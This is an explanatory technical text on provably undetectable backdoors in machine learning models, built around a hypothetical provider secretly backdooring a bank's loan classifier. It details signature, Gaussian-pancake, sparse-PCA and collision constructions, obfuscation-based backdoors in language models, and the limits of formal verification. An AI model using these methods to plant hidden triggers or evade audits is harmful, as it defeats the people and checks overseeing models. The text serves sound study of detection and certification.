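An experiment can show only that particular searches failed to find a trigger, and a better search may still find it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a cat-and-mouse game between people who plant backdoors and people who detect them. To avoid this, they defined what makes a backdoor undetectable and proved that some backdoors meet the definition.

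Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of efficient algorithms. The first trains a model $\tilde h$ and returns it with a secret key. The second takes an application and the key, and changes the application slightly to reverse the decision of $\tilde h$. Let $h$ be a model from honest training. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if $h$ and $\tilde h$ are computationally indistinguishable to testers who can only query them. The provider can raise $n$, the size of the problem, to make the key harder to guess. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker property for testers who learn only averages over the data distribution, such as the error rate. A client that relies only on held-out validation is one of these weaker testers.

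The provider can start with a simple trigger based on a checksum, a short summary computed from a longer string. The trigger treats an application as a long string of bits, divides the bits into $n$ groups, and checks whether the number of ones in each group is odd or even. It fires if all $n$ results match a secret pattern that the provider chose at random. A given application matches with probability $2^{-n}$. Yet the provider can make any application match by flipping at most one bit in each group, and can use one further bit to set the model's decision.

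Queries are already very unlikely to find this trigger. Each application that doesn't activate it rules out only one of the $2^n$ possible patterns, so $q$ queries find the trigger with probability at most $q/2^n$, however the bank chooses them. With $n = 40$ groups, ten million queries have about a 1 in 110,000 chance of finding it, and the paper's example has 2,048 groups.

The checksum is weak because anyone who reads the program finds its secret pattern. Someone who collects enough altered applications can also work it out, and one is enough if they know how the bits are grouped. A customer who learned the pattern could set up a rival profile-cleaning business, and a bank that learned it could produce as many triggered applications as its investigators wanted.

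Snoogle needs a condition that the model can check but that nobody can learn to satisfy by studying the model. Digital signatures provide one, because the verification key is enough to recognise a valid signature and no help in making one. Split each application $x$ into three parts: $w$, which holds nearly all the content; a single bit $y$; and a block $\sigma$ long enough to hold a signature. The backdoored model is

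$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $+1$ means approve and $-1$ means refuse. The model contains the verification key, and Snoogle keeps the signing key. To clean a customer's profile, Snoogle sets $y$ to 0, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$. If signatures are $n$ bits long, this changes at most $n+1$ bits of the application.

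The application must have room for the signature's bits in places where nobody will notice or care. The cents in a loan amount carry fewer than seven bits, while signatures in common use take several hundred, so Snoogle could not fit one into an amount like $20,013.37. It would need something like a scanned document or a long free-text field.

### Why finding a difference means forging a signature

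Suppose a tester $T$ could find an application on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ disagree. The two models differ only on applications that contain a valid signature, so this application must contain one. Since $T$ never had the signing key, it must have forged the signature, which is supposed to be infeasible.

Cryptographers make this argument exact by using the tester $T$ to build a forger, an algorithm that receives a verification key and must produce a valid signature without the signing key. The forger trains an honest model $h$, builds $\tilde h$ around the verification key, which doesn't require the signing key, and lets $T$ query the result. It checks every application $T$ submits for a valid signature. If $T$ finds a disagreement one time in a thousand, the forger succeeds at least as often, in roughly the same time. In a secure signature scheme, every efficient forger has a negligible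 chance of success, so any efficient $T$ has a negligible chance of finding a disagreement. An argument that converts any solution of one problem into a solution of another is called a reduction.

It remains to show that a tester who cannot find a disagreement cannot detect the backdoor in some other way. The argument behind the $np$ bound settles this. Run a tester $A$ on both models with the same coin tosses. As long as no query contains a valid signature, both runs receive the same answers and therefore go on to the same next query. It follows that

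$$\left|\Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]\right| \leq \Pr[A \text{ submits a validly signed application}],$$

where $A^{h}$ is the tester's verdict after querying $h$, and 1 stands for "backdoored". The reduction shows that the right-hand side is negligible.

For random tests, the right-hand side was the chance of hitting the faulty inputs by luck. Here it is the chance of hitting them with any efficient strategy, including one that adapts each query to the earlier answers. Adapting doesn't help the tester, because every answer comes from $h$ until the tester submits a valid signature. Snoogle chose its keys independently of $h$, so those answers contain no information about the keys.

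Random sampling is one such strategy, so the theorem also covers held-out validation. As long as ordinary applicants do not have the signing key,

$$\left|\mathrm{err}_D(\tilde h)-\mathrm{err}_D(h)\right| \leq \Pr_{x\sim D}[x \text{ contains a valid signature}],$$

which is again negligible. Snoogle can take the best model it knows how to train, add the backdoor, and deliver it with its accuracy intact.

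"Negligible" describes what happens as $n$ grows, so the theorem alone gives no figure for a particular model. Common signature schemes are designed so that the best known attack takes about $2^{128}$ steps. A bank querying the model a billion times a second since the beginning of the universe would have made about $2^{88}$ queries.

The theorem also limits what a client can learn about robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not alter the output. Even if a training method produces robust models, Snoogle can add the signature backdoor to one of them. Every application then has a slightly altered version on which Snoogle can dictate the decision. No efficient tester with black-box access can tell the two models apart, so the backdoored model will almost always pass any efficient test that the robust model passes. A bank therefore cannot get a worst-case guarantee of robustness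 from queries unless there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. Goldwasser and colleagues see undetectable backdoors as a major obstacle to certifying robustness, and their argument also applies to training methods not yet invented.

### What someone can learn from altered applications

The bank may obtain an application that Snoogle has altered, perhaps from a customer who confesses. Snoogle's customers also have altered applications and may want to make more without paying. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing altered applications does not help anyone make new ones.

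The definition of non-replicability compares two kinds of observer, neither of whom has the key. Both have the model, but only the first can buy altered versions of applications from Snoogle, as many as time allows, choosing each request in light of earlier results. Each observer tries to produce a pair of similar applications that get different decisions, and the altered one must not be one that Snoogle supplied. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient observer of the first kind, there is an efficient observer of the second kind whose chance of success is lower by at most a negligible amount. The definition uses this comparison because even ordinary models would fail a requirement that nobody without the key can find a small change that reverses a decision. They often have adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong, and finding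 these requires no secret.

The signature backdoor meets this definition if the signature scheme is strongly unforgeable, meaning that nobody without the signing key can produce a new valid signature, even on a message that was already signed. An observer who buys altered applications from Snoogle therefore cannot create a new one that contains a valid signature. If a new one does reverse a decision, it exploits a weakness that $h$ already had. An observer who bought nothing could have found the same weakness by generating their own pair of keys, putting their verification key into a copy of the model, and making altered applications to use in place of Snoogle's.

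For the profile-cleaning business, this is an advantage over the checksum. Each signature covers the rest of the application, so a customer's altered form is of no use to a friend with a different name and income. If the bank undoes the alteration on a confiscated form, the approval turns into a refusal, which is a reason for suspicion. But an honest model might also have a few such reversals, and the bank can't make a second example either, so it can't show that this one was not an accident.

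### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which cryptographers can construct from any one-way function. A one-way function is quick to compute, but given a typical output, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces it. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though most cryptographers believe they do. If they don't, the signatures that protect software updates and bank transfers can be forged too, so a client could hardly rely on that possibility for its defence. A tester with unlimited time could still find the trigger by trying every possible value of $\sigma$.

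The provider must also be free to put a signature check inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a neural network can carry out the check, and that a network that is already deep enough needs no extra layers for it. The check still adds other parts to the network. In the *BadNets* arrangement, where the client prescribes the exact design, a client that received the weights could therefore see that the network did not match. A client that can only query Snoogle's servers cannot see the design.

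Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check from someone who reads the network, which is the larger limit. A bank with white-box access might recognise a signature verifier running alongside its loan classifier and remove it. The bank still could not produce an application that triggers the backdoor, because the reduction works even if the tester has the complete description of $\tilde h$, including the verification key. For certain simple kinds of model, the same paper gives different constructions that are meant to stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

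## Does seeing the weights solve the problem?

A bank that holds the weights can look for the signature check, so a provider who expects an inspection needs a backdoor that leaves the whole model looking honestly trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property white-box undetectability. It differs from black-box undetectability only in that the tester can inspect the whole model rather than only query it.

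A claim that a backdoor is undetectable always applies to a particular training method. A backdoor that nobody can find in models trained one way could be obvious in models trained another way.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

Many training methods begin by drawing random numbers. In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the provider runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with these numbers. The algorithm is random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It treats an application $x$ as a list of $d$ numbers and draws $N$ random vectors $g_1, \dots, g_N$ of the same length. Each entry comes from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm also draws a random offset $b_i$ between 0 and 1 for each vector. The finished model is

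$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right),$$

where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) and $\mathrm{sgn}$ gives $+1$ for approval or $-1$ for refusal. Training sets only the weights $w_i$. The vectors $g_i$ form a hidden layer that stays as the random draw left it.

Snoogle first picks a secret list $s$ of $d$ numbers, most of them zero. It then draws each $g_i$ from an altered distribution, under which $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is almost exactly a half-integer such as $-1.5$, $0.5$ or $3.5$. To use the backdoor, it adds $s$ to a customer's application. Each cosine's angle then moves by some number of full turns plus half a turn. Full turns make no difference and half a turn reverses the cosine's sign, so every term in the sum changes sign and the decision flips. An invented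 model with three terms shows the effect:

| Weight $w_i$ | Angle before (turns) | Term before | $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ | Angle after (turns) | Term after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 3.5 | 3.60 | −0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | −0.25 | −1.5 | −1.20 | 0.25 |
| −0.9 | 0.95 | −0.86 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.86 |
| Sum | | −0.62 (refuse) | | | 0.62 (approve) |

In an honestly trained model, the fourth column would contain arbitrary numbers such as 3.12 or −1.77, and adding $s$ would raise some terms and lower others without any pattern. The dot products in the tampered model are only approximately half-integers, so the proof also assumes that the sum is never too close to zero. If some applications violate this assumption, the guarantee still holds for the others.

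The change to the application can be small. Suppose an application has 10,000 entries and $s$ has $k = 100$ nonzero entries. The construction gives $s$ a length of $2\sqrt{k} = 20$, so each altered entry moves by about 2. Whether anyone would notice depends on the scale of those entries. In theory, Snoogle can make $k$ as small a power of $d$ as it likes. But the proof only guarantees that finding the secret is as hard as solving a hard problem in $k$ dimensions, which is no useful protection for a key confined to ten entries.

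### Why the tampered vectors look ordinary

Each $g_i$ is a point in $d$-dimensional space. Honest points form a round cloud, while Snoogle's lie on thin parallel sheets perpendicular to $s$, which is why cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In the example with $k = 100$, the sheets are 0.05 apart, while the cloud's standard deviation is 1 in every direction. An auditor who knew $s$ could prove the tampering by computing the dot products and finding that they are all half-integers.

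An auditor who doesn't know $s$ has to search for a direction along which the sheets are visible. Along most other directions, they overlap and can't be told apart. Looking for a direction with unusual variance doesn't help, because the sheets are so closely spaced that the cloud has almost exactly the normal spread even along $s$.

Goldwasser and colleagues' claim that no efficient search works depends on the hardness of a problem called continuous learning with errors. Bruna and colleagues showed in 2021 that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In these lattice problems, the grid is described only by long steps between its points, and the task is to find short steps or estimate the length of the shortest one. This becomes very hard as the number of dimensions grows. Cryptographers already rely on such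 problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and the proof needs at least one of two standard lattice problems to be hard even for those machines.

The rest of the proof is a reduction. If a tester could tell the two kinds of model apart, anyone could take a batch of vectors of unknown origin, use them as the hidden layer, train the weights $w_i$ in the normal way and run the tester on the finished model. The result would show whether the vectors came from the round cloud or from the pancakes, which is assumed to be infeasible.

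This backdoor can survive even if the bank chooses the data and the algorithm and Snoogle discloses the random numbers it used. When the bank repeats the run with those numbers, it gets the same weights, because Snoogle did run the agreed training. Proving this therefore does not rule out the backdoor unless the proof also covers where the random numbers came from.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The provider draws the hidden layer's weights from a distribution that is slightly stretched along a secret direction with few non-zero entries. Moving an application along that direction makes the inputs to the units vary more, which lets the provider raise the model's output. To detect the stretch, an auditor would have to solve a problem called sparse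 PCA. This problem is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has hidden a small, fully connected group of nodes in a large random network.

Any Snoogle customer can copy the Fourier backdoor, unlike the signature backdoor, because every customer's application changes by the same $s$. A customer who subtracts the original form from the altered one has the key and can clean profiles for friends. A bank with both forms could do the same subtraction and check the half-integers. Snoogle therefore has to choose between the Fourier backdoor, which an inspector cannot recognise, and the signature backdoor, which an inspector might recognise but outsiders cannot copy. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can avoid both weaknesses.

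### Deep networks that confuse distant inputs

The networks in these two constructions have a single hidden layer. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a result about backdoors in networks with many layers. Their backdoor creates collisions, which are pairs of quite different inputs that produce nearly identical outputs, whereas Snoogle's original scheme makes two nearly identical applications get opposite decisions.

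The theorem covers networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is random and frozen. It takes the $n$ numbers of the input and computes $m$ weighted sums of them, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers, which training never changes.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences by more than fixed factors. If two inputs to these layers are far apart, the outputs must be too.
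- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values in a digital image.

Random compression of this kind is a standard way to shrink data because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs, but only for a limited list of inputs fixed in advance. Among all possible inputs, some pairs that are far apart almost certainly end up in nearly the same place.

A rough count shows why. Let $A$ be the table of first-layer weights, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and let $z$ be a list of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. Each of the $m$ sums in $Az$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$. For small $\kappa$, the chance that one sum lands within $\kappa\sqrt{n}$ of zero is roughly $\kappa$, and the chance that all $m$ do is roughly $\kappa^m$. About $2^n\kappa^m$ of the $2^n$ possible lists $z$ therefore meet this condition. This number exceeds one when $\kappa$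 is larger than about $2^{-n/m}$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, even an honest first layer probably has some $z$ for which every sum is around $10^{-28}$, compared with a typical size of 100.

Such a $z$ almost certainly exists, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. The provider gets round this by choosing $z$ at random before drawing $A$. It then draws each row of $A$ from the Gaussian distribution, restricted to rows whose sum with $z$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

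$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax,$$

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for $x$ and $x+z$ and give almost the same output.

### How well the altered first layer is hidden

An honest layer usually has vectors like $z$ as well, so planting one makes the layer look only slightly different. The provider's method favours tables $A$ that have more such vectors than usual, but Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of these vectors varies little from one table to the next, so the bias is small. They measure it by total variation distance, the largest difference that any test, however long it runs, can achieve between its chances of flagging a backdoored model and an honest one. This distance is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors, even if the test sees the full description of the model. The later layers add no further evidence because the provider trains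 them honestly.

This bound does not depend on any lattice problem, so it holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. But it is weaker than the 2022 guarantee in another respect, because $\sqrt{m/n}$ shrinks too slowly to count as negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple test that achieves a difference of this order. The auditor adds up the squares of all the entries of $A$. In an honest layer, the total averages $mn$. Tampering forces each row's inner product with $z$ to be nearly zero, which removes one of the row's $n$ dimensions of variation, so the tampered total averages about $mn - m$.

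With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest layer and 999,900 for a tampered one, but it varies by about 1,400 from layer to layer by chance. An auditor who received one model of each kind in random order could use this test to do only slightly better than guessing. The evidence adds up over many models, though, so a regulator who examined a thousand independently tampered models from Snoogle would find the average total low by about two standard errors.

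Bogdanov and colleagues tested the construction by training a small network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers from which a simple classifier could identify the garment with about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Adding a scaled-up $z$ to a picture of an ankle boot changed the picture visibly, but the network's output stayed closer to the original output than the output for another ankle boot did. The first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 sums. For these values, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57 before including constants and logarithms, which is too large to guarantee much concealment. The paper leaves the exact distance for such networks to later work.

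### The dispute over what the key is worth

A backdoor gives the provider exclusive power only if other people cannot get the same effect without the key $z$. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient attacker can produce without $z$, divided by the largest gap between the outputs for $x$ and $x+z$. If this ratio is above 1, the key lets its holder produce a smaller gap than any efficient attacker can without it.

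For their own construction, they prove a lower bound that grows as $2^{n/m}$, assuming that lattice problems are hard. This bound falls with each added layer. The construction uses leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. At the common setting of 0.01, each layer can reduce the bound by a factor of 100. Vafa lists no hard limit on depth in his lecture, but a deeper network needs stronger compression to keep the same guarantee.

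They also tested a single layer with 100 inputs. The planted $z$ produced sums of combined size around $10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03 with ten rows and 0.13 with thirty. That suggests a strength of about a billion, far more than the theorem promises. But a planted vector this extreme makes the honest and tampered layers statistically distinguishable. They think it plausible, but have not proved, that every test able to tell the layers apart would take too long to run.

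They criticise the 2022 lattice construction for having a strength below 1. They report that anyone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued the opposite, that the key needs a far smaller change than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. The model's formula partly supports the critics. A step of length 1 in any direction typically moves each cosine's angle by roughly a full turn, which is enough to scramble the sum, while the key in the earlier example has length 20. A scrambled sum doesn't always reverse the decision, but an attacker can try many short steps.

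If the criticism is right, the undetectability proof still stands, since it concerns only whether anyone can detect the tampering from the weights. But Snoogle could not charge much for using its secret, because any competent programmer could offer the same service. For the bank, a loan model that strangers can manipulate is no safer than one that only Snoogle can manipulate.

The 2026 backdoor also has limits in the loan example. Snoogle could add $z$ to an approved application to get a very different form that the model treats almost identically. But $z$ is random, so Snoogle can't choose what the new form contains. It also can't use $z$ to turn a refusal into an approval. As in the lattice construction, anyone who sees both versions of an input can subtract one from the other to obtain the key. Bogdanov and colleagues ask whether a provider could plant stronger forms of control.

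They also suggest a legitimate use. A provider could reveal $z$ to prove that it trained a model, and anyone could check the claim with two queries, one on an input of all zeros and one on $z$.

### Hiding the check by obfuscation

A provider could also keep the signature backdoor and try to hide it by obfuscating the code, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same job but reveals little about how. One form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues judged this guarantee too weak to give white-box undetectability by itself. One difficulty is that it does not cover an honest model and its backdoored version, because their outputs differ wherever a valid signature appears.

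Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) later used obfuscation, under strong cryptographic assumptions, to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and in language models. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that obfuscation is so inefficient that these constructions remain far from practical. They add that the honest models in the comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits, because otherwise the presence of one would reveal the backdoor. A bank could therefore refuse any model that contains an obfuscated circuit, unless honest providers had some reason to deliver such models too.

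### Which models the theorems cover

The two 2022 constructions and the 2026 one for deep networks all need a random layer that training doesn't change. Most modern networks also start from random weights, but training adjusts all of them. Tampering with the starting weights of such a network would still be hard to detect. If no efficient test can distinguish tampered starting weights from untampered ones, then none can distinguish the networks that the same efficient training produces from them, because a tester could otherwise train from the starting weights and test the result. It is uncertain whether the backdoor would still work. Snoogle's key depends on dot products that are almost exactly half-integers, and training could easily shift them by a quarter or more. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further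 training.

Ordinary ReLU units violate the second constraint of the 2026 theorem because they turn all negative inputs into zero. A final layer that reduces everything to a few categories also violates it, which is why the Fashion-MNIST network produced a list of numbers and a separate classifier named the garments. The theorem excludes the bank's complete loan model for the same reason, since that model has only two possible outputs. Snoogle could still build the loan model on top of a network the theorem covers, and the tampering would be just as hard to detect. But any two refused applications give the same output, so the claim that only the key holder can find collisions would not hold for the final decision.

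*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse PCA to hide a backdoor in the final layers of already trained image classifiers. Its proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, not with the direct output of honest training.

None of these theorems establishes white-box undetectability for a standard language model trained end to end. Such a model learns its first layer along with the rest, and it contains neither a frozen random compression nor an obfuscated circuit. A client with the weights might be able to find a backdoor in such a model, but the theorems don't guarantee that an efficient method exists. Experiments are needed to determine whether practical scanners can find the backdoors that providers might actually plant.

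## When can every possible input be checked?

A bank can rule out a hidden trigger completely if its application form has few enough possible combinations of answers to test them all. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions has $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million. At 100,000 decisions a second, the bank could run the model on all of them in about ten seconds. Exhaustive testing gives a worst-case guarantee from black-box access alone, provided that the model always gives the same decision for the same answers and that Snoogle can't swap the model afterwards. Cryptography doesn't help Snoogle here, because a form with so few combinations can't hold a signature that would be hard to guess.

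Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the work. Forty questions would take the same machine about four months, and sixty would take 365,000 years. A question that asks for a number adds more work, since a requested amount of up to 100,000 dollars, given to the cent, has ten million possible values. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has $256^{784}$ possible versions, a number with 1,889 digits.

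As with random tests, the bank also needs to know the correct decisions. If it had them for every form, it could look them up and would not need a model. Without them, it can still check rules that compare the model's decisions with one another. Suppose "yes" is the favourable answer to each of the 20 questions. The bank can check all 10.5 million pairs of forms that differ in a single answer to confirm that changing a "no" to a "yes" never turns an approval into a refusal.

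### Proving a property without listing the inputs

Formal verification can prove such rules for sets of inputs far too large to list. The bank gives a program called a verifier the network's weights and a specification, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in that region. The verifier either finds a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks the condition), proves that none exists, or stops without an answer.

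For networks built from ReLU units, the proof splits into cases. Each case assumes, for every unit, whether it passes its input on or outputs zero. Under those assumptions the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly decide whether it breaks the condition anywhere in the region. But each unit that could do either doubles the number of cases, so 300 such units give $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$.

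*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that delays these splits. It solves the linear part first, temporarily allowing a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then fixes the inconsistencies, splitting a unit only when necessary. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), many problems need few or no splits, which makes the method practical.

No known method for checking every possible input avoids exponential time in the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that shows why. Each problem encodes a logic puzzle, made of clauses such as "A, or not B, or C", as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The verifier finds a counterexample exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore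 solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

### Trading completeness for speed

Bound propagation is quicker because it replaces each unit with simple upper and lower limits. Take a network with one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and two ReLU units, which computes the score

$$s(x) = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 0.5).$$

Suppose the bank wants proof that the score never exceeds 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, so the claim is correct. The crudest method bounds each unit separately. The first unit's output is at most 1 and the second's is at least 0, so this method shows only that the score is at most 1, which is too loose to prove the 0.6 limit.

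Straight lines do better because they keep track of the fact that both units depend on the same $x$. Between $-1$ and $1$, the first unit's output lies on or below the line $(x+1)/2$. The second unit's output lies on or above the line $\alpha(x-0.5)$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Therefore

$$s(x) \leq \frac{x+1}{2} - 2\alpha(x-0.5).$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is 0.75. No other slope gives a tighter bound, so the claim remains unproved. The verifier can then split the first unit into two cases. If $x$ is negative, both units and the network output zero. If $x$ is positive, the first unit outputs exactly $x$, and choosing $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a bound of 0.5. This proves the claim with two cases, whereas splitting both units would have produced up to four.

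In deeper networks, an algorithm called CROWN applies such lines layer by layer, working back from the output until it has a bound in terms of the input alone. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives its running time for $m$ layers of $n$ units as at most proportional to $m^2n^3$, which is polynomial. However, CROWN is incomplete, meaning that it fails to prove some true claims. A complete verifier proves or disproves every claim, given enough time. The leading tools start with bound propagation and split units only where the bounds are too loose.

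### What verifiers can handle

ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, was an early test of these methods. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. Researchers wrote ten properties for the networks, which gave 186 cases to check. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The property held in 139 and failed in 47.

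The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the competition's main track. It proved 1,982 claims and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results on some of the tasks were:

| Network | Number of weights | Property | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turn advice meets a stated condition | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box around a sentence and its rephrasings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
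| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class after a tiny change to any or all pixels | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same class after a small change to any or all pixels | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. If the region is small enough, most ReLU units stay on one side of zero throughout it and need no splitting, even in a network with 138 million weights. Transformers are harder for their size because they contain more complicated operations than ReLU. The success rates also depend on which questions are chosen. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 set and left out images that simple bound propagation could verify, so the 80% rate is for harder cases.

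None of the networks in the table is a large language model. In the sentence task, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. A proof therefore covers every point in the box, but the numbers for a new rephrasing of the sentence might fall outside it.

Another of the competition's tasks resembles the bank's problem more closely. Its designers hid counterexamples in networks with up to 1.7 million weights, making them hard to find by ordinary gradient-based search. On the task's 60 questions, a simple tool that combined such a search with bound propagation found no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45, proved 14 claims, and gave one answer that the organisers penalised. A verifier with access to the weights can thus find faults that a standard search misses, although these faults were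 not hidden cryptographically.

Verifiers have bugs too. The competition organisers recorded 94 answers from one leading tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A client can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but most tools provide no comparable way to check a claim that no counterexample exists. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions. The designers had removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples, so nobody could tell from the results whether some of those proofs were wrong. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

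Rounding also makes checking harder, because many verifiers analyse networks in exact arithmetic, while computers run them with limited precision. The computed decision for an input very close to the boundary may therefore differ from the one the analysis predicts.

### What a specification can say

The bank can state that a higher income never turns approval into refusal. Formally, if $x'$ differs from $x$ only in having a higher income, and $h(x) = +1$, then $h(x') = +1$. The bank can also require that changing only an applicant's recorded sex leaves the decision the same. Rules like these compare two runs of the same network, and the competition's standard specification language could not express them directly until 2026. That year's contest included 50 questions about whether ACAS Xu networks respond to an input in a consistent direction, and four tools found a counterexample to every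 one. Nobody had planted those faults, so a counterexample alone is not evidence of sabotage.

Robustness needs more careful wording. Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one application $x_0$:

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) = h(x_0).$$

The left-hand side means that no entry changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The bank cannot require the condition to hold around every application. If the requested amount rises one cent at a time from a sum the model approves to one it refuses, the decision must flip at some step. A rule that no change of less than a dollar may affect the decision would therefore force the model to ignore the amount. The bank could instead require the same decision for all amounts with the same whole number of dollars. This rule prevents Snoogle from using the cents as a trigger and still allows the model to refuse large loans.

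A verifier needs a mathematical condition to check, and "every loan decision is right" can't be written as one because nobody has a formula for who will repay. Where a formula is missing, some designers use a second network as the definition. In one competition task, a generator network produces distorted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier proves that a classifier labels all of them correctly. The guarantee covers only distortions that the generator can produce. Similarly, a proof that income has the right effect on loan decisions doesn't prevent Snoogle from refusing everybody in a small postcode.

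### Why undetectable backdoors obstruct certification

If the bank had an efficient certifier $C$ that always passed robust models and never passed backdoored ones, it could use $C$ to distinguish an honest robust model $h$ from a version $\tilde h$ with an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that no such certifier exists, because undetectability means that no efficient test can distinguish the two.

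Passing only some of the good models does not avoid the problem. Undetectability requires

$$\Pr[C \text{ passes } h] \leq \Pr[C \text{ passes } \tilde h] + \text{a negligible amount}.$$

If $C$ never passes a backdoored model, the right-hand side is negligible, so $C$ must also reject almost every honest model from that training method.

Whether this argument applies depends on what the certifier can access. If the certifier can only submit queries, the signature backdoor is enough. Formal verifiers read the weights, so for them the argument requires a backdoor that also stays hidden in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues' Fourier construction provides one, and it works even when the provider trains the final weights with a method designed for robustness. But the argument also requires the honest models to be robust. If Bogdanov and colleagues' criticism of the Fourier models is right,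 the honest models are not robust, and a correct certifier would reject both honest and tampered models.

### Ways round the obstruction

The theorem limits only efficient certifiers, so a client can use a slow one. A complete verifier that works through every split will eventually determine whether any input causes misbehaviour. This is realistic for small networks, but not for a network with a well-built signature backdoor, because finding a counterexample that exposed the backdoor would require forging a signature.

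A client can also use a certifier that rejects many good models, as CROWN does when its bounds are too loose. This is useful only if honest providers can supply models that pass, which is a reason to train networks specifically to be verifiable.

Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained in this way to classify small colour pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change within the stated limit alters the answer. With a limit of 2/255 of the brightness range for each colour value, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. With a limit of 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, the verifier left about 5% of 60,000 questions unsettled even after 1,000 seconds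 on each.

Even so, certificates of this kind would expose the signature backdoor to a client with the weights. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 colour values, and Snoogle could hide a signature of several hundred bits by changing some of them by 1/255. Every picture would have a version within the 2/255 limit on which Snoogle dictates the answer, so a sound verifier could not certify any picture. A client who had asked for a network as verifiable as the one with 66% certified accuracy could therefore see that this one falls short, without finding the trigger, by trying to certify 20 random pictures. The chance that an honestly trained network that met the requirement would fail on all 20 is less than one in a billion.

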